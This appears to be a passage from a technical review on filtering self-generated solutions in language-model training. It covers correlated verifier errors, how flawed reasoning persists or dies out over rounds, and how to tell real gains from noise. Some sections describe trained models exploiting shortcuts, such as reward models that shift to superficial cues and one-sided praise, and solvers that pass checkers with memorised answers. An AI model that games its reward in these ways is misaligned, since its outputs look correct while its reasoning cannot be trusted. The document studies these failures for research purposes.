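When verifiers miss the same flaws, requiring all three to approve a solution lowers the flawed share by only half a percentage point compared with using one verifier, and it discards about 1,450 more sound solutions. The two-of-three rule does better on both measures. When the verifiers' misses are independent, requiring all three approvals is much more effective. A team therefore needs to know how its verifiers' errors overlap before it can choose a rule.

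### How often judges make the same mistakes

Researchers measure the overlap by recording, for each item, whether each judge was wrong, and then correlating these records. A correlation of 0 means that two judges err independently, and a correlation of 1 means that they always err together. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ, their votes carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

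independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ, so adding judges eventually stops helping.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had models choose the better of two responses. Five small open-weight models, each with two prompt styles, formed ten judges with an average error correlation of 0.21, equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%, but their error correlation was 0.56. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and the three together were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

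Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found even less independence in a larger panel. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, on 1,000 items that 100 people had also labelled. The panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models agreed on 319 items, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. Some items are ambiguous, so a shared "error" may sometimes be a defensible reading. But the correlation was about as high on a set of response pairs with clear labels, where the panel was right 93% of the time.

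Under the assumptions of the worked example, roughly 15% of flawed solutions would pass all three verifiers if the verifiers' misses had a correlation of 0.21. That share would rise to roughly 22% at 0.39, the average in Kohli's panel, and 28% at 0.56. However, both studies used preference or classification tasks, and their correlations include every kind of error. Neither measured how often judges pass the same flawed solution with a correct answer, so these figures are better treated as a warning than as an estimate.

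A low average correlation doesn't guarantee reliable majority decisions either. Hossain and colleagues simulated errors concentrated in a group of judges that tended to favour responses because of their position. As they raised the share of affected pairs to 20%, the correlation among all judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, so the panel looked more independent while its majority decisions became less reliable.

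Better ways of combining judges' votes haven't solved the problem. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and statistically modeling each judge's errors. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges, and the best single judge matched or beat the whole panel. Hossain and colleagues' rules, which discount agreement among judges that err together, did no better than a plain majority on eight factuality data sets. A team with a few hundred labels should therefore use them to find its best verifier before considering adding others.

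### Which differences between verifiers help

A good first step is to use a verifier from a different family than the model that writes the solutions. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models on nine benchmarks and measured how much more accurate a model's answers became when a verifier could reject some of them. Verifiers from another family helped most, followed by verifiers from the same family, then models checking their own solutions. Stronger models were more likely to accept wrong solutions from themselves or their own family. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) offers an explanation: a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer.

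Verifiers from a different family than the solver aren't necessarily independent of each other. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel's effective size fell from 2.2 to 1.9. In each of the three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. Mixing strong and weak models helped more in Hossain and colleagues' tests, where the errors of frontier and small open-weight judges had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small judges to six frontier ones raised the effective size from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small judges were much less accurate, so a filter that requires all judges to agree would reject many sound solutions.

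Rewording the prompt changes little. Kohli's panel was worth about 2.2 independent judges under every wording, and asking the judges to reason first made their errors slightly more correlated. Prompts that ask for different kinds of checks can help more. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) reports that small models caught the vast majority of reasoning errors with a set of such prompts. But those prompts rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs, and the researchers had to search for a second set that accepted more of them. If three verifiers each rejected that many sound solutions independently, only about 25% would pass all three.

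Splitting the work into many small checks can also reject many sound solutions. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) runs one check for each type of error on every step, and accepts a solution only if no check finds an error. With six error types and ten steps, each solution goes through 60 checks, and if each check independently raises a false alarm 1% of the time, only 55% of sound solutions pass. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) describes a less strict design, in which verifiers differ in their underlying model, the aspect they check and their method, and the system picks the candidate with the most approvals.

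The most promising difference between checks is in the evidence they use. Several models reading the same prose may all accept a smoothly written but invalid step, while a program that recomputes the arithmetic or runs the method on changed numbers isn't influenced by the wording. Hegde points out that when a model critiques its own output, its reasoning doesn't improve unless something external indicates which answers need revising. Asking the model for a test isn't enough either if the same model then judges whether the solution passed.

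Even a weak program can work better with a model verifier than a second model does. If a program passes 70% of flawed solutions and 97% of sound ones, and its misses are independent of the model's, the two together keep 28% of flawed solutions and 87% of sound ones. Two of the model verifiers with shared misses keep 31% and 81%. The independence assumption needs testing, because a wrong plan with correct arithmetic might pass both the program and the model. None of these studies measured how the errors of programs and model judges overlap.

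Disagreements between verifiers help identify which solutions a person should read. Gupta and Joshi report that samples on which verifiers disagreed were mostly incorrect. In *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (2026), researchers read the 17 solutions on which their verifier and GPT-5.4 disagreed. Their verifier was wrong on 13, and in 10 of those it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Reading only these solutions misses any gap that no verifier detects, so a team should also read some solutions that every verifier accepted.

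A team can use hand-labelled flawed solutions to measure how often verifiers miss the same flaws. Suppose three verifiers each pass 24 of 60 flawed solutions. If their errors were independent, about four solutions would pass all three. If 18 do, the verifiers mostly miss the same flaws, and adding a similar verifier would mainly remove sound solutions. The team should choose its next check by how many of those 18 it catches, then confirm the result on newly labelled solutions.

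## Whether flawed solutions multiply or die out over rounds

Self-training usually runs for several rounds, so a flawed solution that passes the filter also affects what the model writes next. Later rounds repair much of the damage from a weak filter if the model writes fewer flawed solutions after each round, but if it writes more, an initially small number of flawed solutions passing the filter grows.

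### A simple model of repeated filtering

The calculation below is a toy model. It assumes that after each round the language model writes sound and flawed traces in exactly the proportions of the set it just trained on, and that α and β never change. Real training meets neither condition exactly, so the numbers indicate the direction of change and are not forecasts.

One round of outcome filtering multiplies the odds of flawed to sound traces by β/α. If the model copies the accepted mix, the next round starts from those odds and multiplies them by β/α again. After t rounds,

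odds(t) = odds(0) · (β/α)^t.

Suppose 40% of a model's traces are flawed, and the filter accepts 95% of sound traces (α = 0.95) and 10% of flawed ones (β = 0.10). The flawed share of accepted solutions is then 6.6% after one round and 0.7% after two. If β equals α, the filter removes sound and flawed traces at the same rate, and the share stays at 40% in every round. If β is higher than α, the share grows. This can happen when the model recalls an answer and finishes in a few lines, but reaches the token limit on long, sound derivations.

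A step verifier also multiplies the odds that a solution is flawed by its pass rate for flawed traces divided by its pass rate for sound ones. If it passes 40% of flawed traces and 90% of sound ones, it multiplies the odds by 0.44 in every round, so the flawed share falls even when β equals α. The table gives the flawed share of accepted solutions in six cases.

| Case | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
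|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.95, β = 0.10 | 40% | 6.6% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| Same average β at the start, but a tenth of the flawed traces recall the answer | 40% | 6.6% | 6.3% | 6.3% |
| β = α | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| α = 0.60, β = 0.95 | 40% | 51% | 63% | 73% |
| β = α, with the step verifier | 40% | 23% | 12% | 5.5% |
| Same, but the verifier always passes a quarter of the flawed traces | 40% | 23% | 19% | 19% |

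The second and last rows matter most in practice, because real flaws differ in how easily they pass. In the second row, a tenth of the flawed traces recall the answer and pass 95% of the time, while the others pass about 0.6% of the time. The average pass rate is still 0.10, so the first round matches the first row. After that, nearly all the remaining flawed traces are ones that recall the answer, and they pass as often as sound traces do.

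In the last row, the verifier passes 20% of the flaws it can detect and all of those it can't, so it again passes 40% of flaws overall at the start. By the third round, almost all the remaining flaws are undetectable to the verifier. The verifier still rejects 10% of the sound traces, so the flawed share then rises slowly, reaching 32% by round 10. A team that measured β or the verifier's catch rate only once, before training, would expect steady improvement in both cases.

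### The case that flaws die out

*RL-STaR* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct argument that self-training removes its own errors. It treats a solution as a chain of N steps, such as 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 → 3 + 3 + 4 → 6 + 4 → 10. Each step has M possible states, only one of which correctly follows from the previous state. The model picks the right state with probability (1 + (M − 1)δ)/M, where δ measures how well it does that step, so δ = 0 means guessing at random and δ = 1 means making no mistakes. In each round, the model writes many solutions, keeps those that end in the right answer, and retrains until its step probabilities match the kept data exactly.

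Chang and colleagues prove that if a model starts out better than random guessing at every reasoning step, or at all steps but one, its accuracy at every step rises toward 100% and solutions with wrong steps disappear from the training set. If it starts at random guessing on two or more steps, training doesn't improve it.

Their smallest example has two steps with two states each. When both steps have the same δ, the next round's value is 2δ/(1 + δ²). Starting from 0.2, δ rises to 0.38, 0.67 and 0.92. Flawed reasoning reaches the right answer only by making two wrong steps, so the odds of flawed to sound solutions in the training set are ((1 − δ)/(1 + δ))². The flawed share is 31% in the first training set, then 16%, 4% and 0.2%. Each round squares the odds, whereas each round of the toy model multiplies them by a constant, so here the flaws disappear faster and faster.

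The flaws disappear faster because β, the chance that a wrong first step still leads to the right answer, falls even though no one checks the steps. A state that is wrong for one problem is right for another, so accepted solutions to the second problem teach the model to continue correctly from that state. Suppose the model should write 6 + 4 but writes 5 + 4. It has learned from another problem that 5 + 4 is 9, so it now reaches a wrong answer and the filter rejects the solution. In the two-step example, β falls from 40% to 4% over three rounds.

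This works only if each step depends on just the one before it, which Chang and colleagues call the Markov assumption. In their counterexample, the second step also depends on the question. After one round, the model has learned to give each question's correct answer whatever the first step was, because every accepted solution to that question ended with that answer. All its solutions then pass the filter, including those with a wrong first step, and the training set never changes again. With the same starting values as before, answer accuracy would be 100% while 31% of the solutions stayed flawed.

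Real language models can always see the question. Chang and colleagues reply that the models mostly rely on the last few steps, which is close to the assumption. The experiments by Jia and Mu described earlier suggest that this reliance depends on the problem. Their model nearly always recovered from an altered step on grade-school problems, but much less often on harder ones. Self-training should therefore remove bad steps more reliably when the model needs its steps to get the answer.

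Chang and colleagues also trained three small language models, GPT-2, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Phi-3-mini, on tasks such as converting decimal numbers to binary. The share of flawed solutions in the training set fell over the rounds, as predicted. However, the researchers had limited each model's view to the previous step, which enforced the theory's assumption instead of testing it. One result is still relevant to ordinary fine-tuning, which is that the models improved faster than the theory predicted because they gave extra probability to the most common steps instead of copying the data exactly. This speeds up the removal of flaws when most solutions are sound, but it would presumably speed up their spread on a problem where most accepted solutions are flawed.

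### What the GRPO theorem assumes

Wen and colleagues make a similar argument for online training with GRPO. With p the share of sound traces and σ the standard deviation of the rewards, they show that in a large group the average advantage is

- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for a sound trace, and
- −p(α − β)/σ for a flawed one.

When α exceeds β, each update raises p on average. Wen and colleagues argue informally, without proof, that α should rise and β fall as the model improves, which would make p rise faster.

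The theorem also requires σ to be above zero, meaning that the group contains both accepted and rejected solutions. On easy problems, this condition often fails while many solutions still contain flawed reasoning. Suppose 70% of a model's solutions are sound and always pass, and 95% of the flawed ones pass too. Then 98.5% of its answers are correct. A group of 16 solutions has a 79% chance of being all correct, in which case the model learns nothing from it. Flawed solutions still have a lower average advantage in theory, but most groups no longer train the model against them.

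The proof uses only the two pass rates, so it isn't specific to sound reasoning. Wen and colleagues also apply it to long and short traces to explain why solutions grow longer during training. By the same argument, training would favour recalling an answer over deriving it on any problem where recall passes more often.

To test their theory, they introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of K solutions has both a correct answer and correct reasoning. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the trace.) If D of G sampled solutions to a problem meet both conditions, the estimate for that problem is

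CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(G − D, K)/C(G, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K items from n. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by DAPO, the variant of GRPO mentioned earlier. By ordinary pass@K, the untrained model caught up and sometimes overtook the trained one as K grew. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The 2025 problems appeared after the base model's training data ended, so memorized answers are an unlikely explanation there. The benefit was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was none on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems.

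A higher CoT-Pass@K means the trained model finds a sound solution to more problems, but not necessarily that a smaller share of its correct answers is flawed, because a model can gain sound and flawed solutions together. Wen and colleagues measured that share separately while repeating the DAPO training, and it fell steadily but slowly on both easy and hard training questions. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easy questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial fraction of those correct answers still had flawed reasoning. On hard questions, the share of answers that were correct rose faster than the share of correct answers that had sound reasoning.

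An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning in all these measurements. Wen and colleagues had it check each solution several times and compared three ways of combining the verdicts, but they confirmed its judgments by hand only on some of the hardest problems. Reinforcement learning also changes how a model writes, and a tidier style could earn better verdicts without better reasoning. The evidence supports a slow decline in flawed reasoning, at least in mathematics, but not its disappearance.

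### The case that flaws persist or grow

Both theorems require flawed traces to pass less often than sound ones. Memorized answers can break this condition, and repeated rounds may lead the model to memorize more answers, because it trains on the same questions and answers each time. This would raise β during training, as in Chang and colleagues' counterexample.

Shortcuts past the checker raise β too, as in the planted-error experiments by Egashira and colleagues. They also tried the opposite error, a checker that rejected correct answers written in one common format. This only delayed training, because the models stopped using the format and then learned normally. Training moves the model toward whatever the checker accepts, which tends to repair a low α but raises β.

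**A wrong rule that fits every training problem.** Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, planted misreadings in Qwen3-4B-Base and tried to train them away. In one, the model read "at most 7" as "less than 7", so it counted one such number in the list 3, 7, 9 instead of two. In each round, the model wrote tasks with programs to compute the answers and attempted each task eight times. It then trained on the attempts whose answers matched the program's, skipping tasks where all or none matched.

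When the answers came from the model's own programs, all 431 tasks that the researchers could check at the start of one run had answers based on the misreading. Flawed solutions that matched these answers were strictly false acceptances, since the answer key was wrong. The model's rate of correct readings never rose above 3%. When the answers came from a program written by a model without the misreading, the rate reached 23% to 58% after three rounds, and 88% after six in the one run that continued.

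However, the corrected models often had a new fault. When the limit wasn't in the list, as with 3, 5, 9 and a limit of 7, they increasingly counted the next number above it and answered three instead of two. This happened in 18% to 38% of samples after three rounds. A rule like "count up to the first number that reaches the limit" gives the right answer whenever the limit is in the list once, and only 4 of the 10,924 tasks the model had written left the limit out, so on the training problems this rule passes as often as the correct one. Chang and colleagues' proof avoids this problem by assuming a training set in which every wrong step is the right step for some other problem, so that mistakes show up.

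A second planted misreading, which counted "the k-th smallest" from zero, stayed almost as common throughout one six-round run, even though the answers used for filtering were mostly right. The model misread the phrase so consistently that it almost never wrote a correct solution, so the filter had almost nothing to keep. In another run, the misreading declined slowly at first but eventually gave way to the correct reading. The first run resembles the case in which too many steps start at random guessing, because no filter can raise the share of a trace that the model never writes.

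The clearest rise in bad reasoning comes from reward models that read two responses, list reasons, and choose the better one. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained such models with GRPO, rewarding them only for choosing the response that people had preferred. They split the human annotators' explanations into separate points and measured the average fraction of these points that a model also gave. This fraction fell from 25% to 21% on general requests and from 24% to 17% on creative writing. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%.

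When a model chooses between two responses, it can easily be right for the wrong reason. A blind guess is right half the time, and relying on superficial features such as length or formatting raises that further. β is therefore high, but flawed reasons multiply in the toy model only if β exceeds α. A small difference would be enough, since an advantage of 1% per update would multiply the odds by about 7.5 in about 200 updates, taking 18% to 62%. The researchers suggest that careful checking has only a weak effect on the reward, so the model drops it in favour of easier cues.

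When the reward also depended on giving the right reasons, agreement with people rose to 37% on general requests, and one-sided praise almost disappeared. Average accuracy on two benchmarks rose from 76.8% to 82.9% for the 14-billion-parameter model. The agreement measure compares a model's reasons only with those the annotators wrote down, so it doesn't count valid reasons they left out. The measure of one-sided praise, which had risen the most without that requirement, doesn't depend on the annotators' list.

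Zhang's five rounds on grade-school problems also suggest that flawed solutions persist. Under outcome filtering, the share of correct-answer solutions that passed the step checks did not improve, though it should have risen each round if the failures were real errors with β well below α. This is weak evidence because, as noted earlier, the checks probably also reacted to wording, which an outcome filter would leave unchanged. The earlier maze experiment is stronger evidence because a program could verify the logs exactly, and valid logs still became much rarer among one model's correct paths during reinforcement learning on answers.

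### New problems bring new flaws

The toy model follows one pool of problems, but a self-trained model that improves starts to solve harder ones, and its first accepted solutions to those are the least reliable. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, grouped accepted solutions by how many attempts the model needed to produce one, and had people and two model judges re-evaluate them.

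| Evaluator | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 28% | 35% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled to a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model | 12% | 18% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 7% | 10% | 13% |

The figures are the shares of solutions that each evaluator rejected, which may include wrong answers that the checker accepted as well as correct answers reached by flawed reasoning. The model judges found the same trend as the human evaluators, but their rejection rates were at most half as high.

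Rao and colleagues also prove that this share rises with the number of attempts, N. If the checker wrongly accepts a fraction ε of bad solutions and a problem's pass rate is exactly 1/N, the bad share of its accepted solutions is ε(N − 1)/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.05, that is 5% at two attempts and 37% at eight. The human figures rise much more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because a problem solved on the eighth attempt is often an easier one that the model happened to fail earlier.

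New problems therefore keep the flawed share above some minimum. If a tenth of each round's accepted solutions come from newly reached problems, and half of those are flawed, at least 5% of all accepted solutions are flawed even if the rest are sound. Sampling more attempts to reach such problems can also fail to improve the model. When Rao and colleagues raised the number of attempts from 2 to 16 in a preference-training loop for Llama-3.1-8B, they got about three times as many training pairs, but the average benchmark score fell from 21.7 to 20.7. They attribute the drop to lucky guesses. They also argue that a solution found once in N attempts forces a larger change in the model even when it is sound, and the experiment doesn't separate the two causes.

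### Telling a real change from noise

Most evidence about what happens over rounds comes from comparing a model before and after training, and such comparisons show differences even when the model has not changed. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured this effect by running an untrained copy of Qwen3-8B through the same evaluation as models that had gone through three rounds of self-training.

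The researchers first tested the common practice of recording one answer per problem, with the model choosing its most probable token at each step. Between two evaluations on 200 MATH problems, the untrained model seemed to learn 6 and forget 9. Most of these changes came from how the server batched requests. When they instead drew 128 solutions per problem and counted a problem as solved or unsolved only when its success rate was clearly above or below one half, the model learned none and forgot one.

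Another common measure counts a problem as newly solvable if the old model failed all its attempts and the new one succeeds at least once. By this rule, the untrained model gained 7 of 25 AIME problems over itself, which can happen by chance. If a model's true success rate on a problem is 1%, it has a 28% chance of failing 128 attempts in a row and a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 128, so the problem looks newly solvable about one time in five. Correct answers to such rarely solved problems are also the most likely to be lucky, so even a real gain is weak evidence of better reasoning.

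Requiring two successes instead of one reduced the false gains but didn't remove them. Xu and colleagues instead combined all 11 evaluations of the untrained model into a baseline of 1,408 solutions per problem, then tested, for each problem, whether the trained model's success rate was higher than the baseline by more than chance would explain. When they treated each of the 11 untrained evaluations in turn as if it came from a trained model, the test found no gains. They found that the noise estimate became stable at about nine baseline evaluations, and they advise against relying on four.

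With this test, training on solutions from a stronger teacher model raised the success rate on 36 of 60 AIME problems, and STaR raised it on 11. Training on majority votes raised it on 19 with one random seed and on 4 with each of two others, so a single run would have been misleading. On the 22 problems that the untrained model solved at most five times in 1,408 attempts, training on the teacher's solutions helped with 8 to 11 and the self-training methods helped with at most 2. The toy model behaves similarly because filtering only changes the proportions of the solutions a model already writes.

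Average accuracy can also rise while a model loses problems it used to solve. On 1,163 problems chosen because the model solved them about half the time, STaR raised accuracy by 5.6 points but lost 106 problems that the model had solved before. The same procedure applied to the untrained model typically lost 8. The study covers one model and three short rounds, and its problem set exaggerates the rate of forgetting, so the counts may differ in other settings.

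Xu and colleagues measured only final answers, but their control also works for the share of solutions with flawed reasoning. A team can draw new solutions from the untrained model several times, filter each set and have the same people or judge model audit it. Suppose five such audits give flawed shares of 12%, 15%, 14%, 17% and 13%. If the share is 12% after three rounds of training, there is no reason to think that the model's reasoning improved.

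### What to log each round

The team should track the share of solutions that human auditors find flawed in each difficulty group. It should sort problems into these groups once, using the first model's success rates, and keep the groups for every later round. Otherwise problems move to the easier group as the model improves, and the share within each group changes even if no solution does. Newly solved problems should have their own group. People should label samples from the first and last rounds and a few in between, since Rao and colleagues' judges missed at least half of the flaws people found.

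Flawed solutions are dying out if the ratio of flawed to sound solutions falls from one round to the next. If the flawed share falls from 15% to 10%, that ratio is multiplied by 0.63, and at the same rate the next share would be 6.5%. If the share instead stays at 10%, the remaining flawed solutions probably pass the filter about as often as sound ones, and someone should read them to find out why.

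**Signs that β is rising.** The probe that asks for an answer without reasoning is worth repeating every few rounds, on both training problems and fresh ones. If the model improves only on the training problems, it is memorizing answers. For reinforcement learning, the team should also record how many groups contain both right and wrong answers. If few do, most problems no longer contribute to training, whether or not the reasoning is sound.

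**Diversity and length.** Useful measures are the number of distinct solution methods per problem, the share of solutions that agree on the most common answer, the average length and the share that hit the token limit. These belong together because agreement can rise while the model is failing. In one of Xu and colleagues' runs, which used majority votes as rewards, the votes became more accurate (from 78% to 85%) and more unanimous between two updates, while the share of evaluation solutions that hit the token limit rose from 47% to 96% because the model had begun to repeat itself endlessly.

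**Accuracy on fresh problems.** The problems should postdate the model's training data or have changed numbers, and must never enter the training set. Some should fall just outside the cases the training problems cover, like the lists without the limit in Chauhan and colleagues' experiment, because a shortcut that works on every training problem fails only there. Drawing 128 solutions to each of 200 problems produces 25,600 per evaluation. A team without the compute to do this every round can do it for the first and last models and use fewer samples in between.

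The table lists patterns that call for a change to the pipeline.

| Pattern over two or more rounds | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The flawed share levels off | Remaining flaws pass as often as sound traces | Read them and add a check that catches that type |
| Answers without reasoning improve only on training problems | Memorized answers | Replace the training problems |
| Most of the flawed solutions come from newly solved problems | Lucky answers on hard problems | Check the reasoning on those problems, or wait until the model solves them more often |
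| Agreement rises while fresh accuracy stalls | The model is settling on a few answers or methods | Go back to an earlier model and sample more varied solutions |
| Fresh accuracy rises but fails on neighbouring cases | A shortcut that fits the training set | Add problems on which the shortcut gives a wrong answer |
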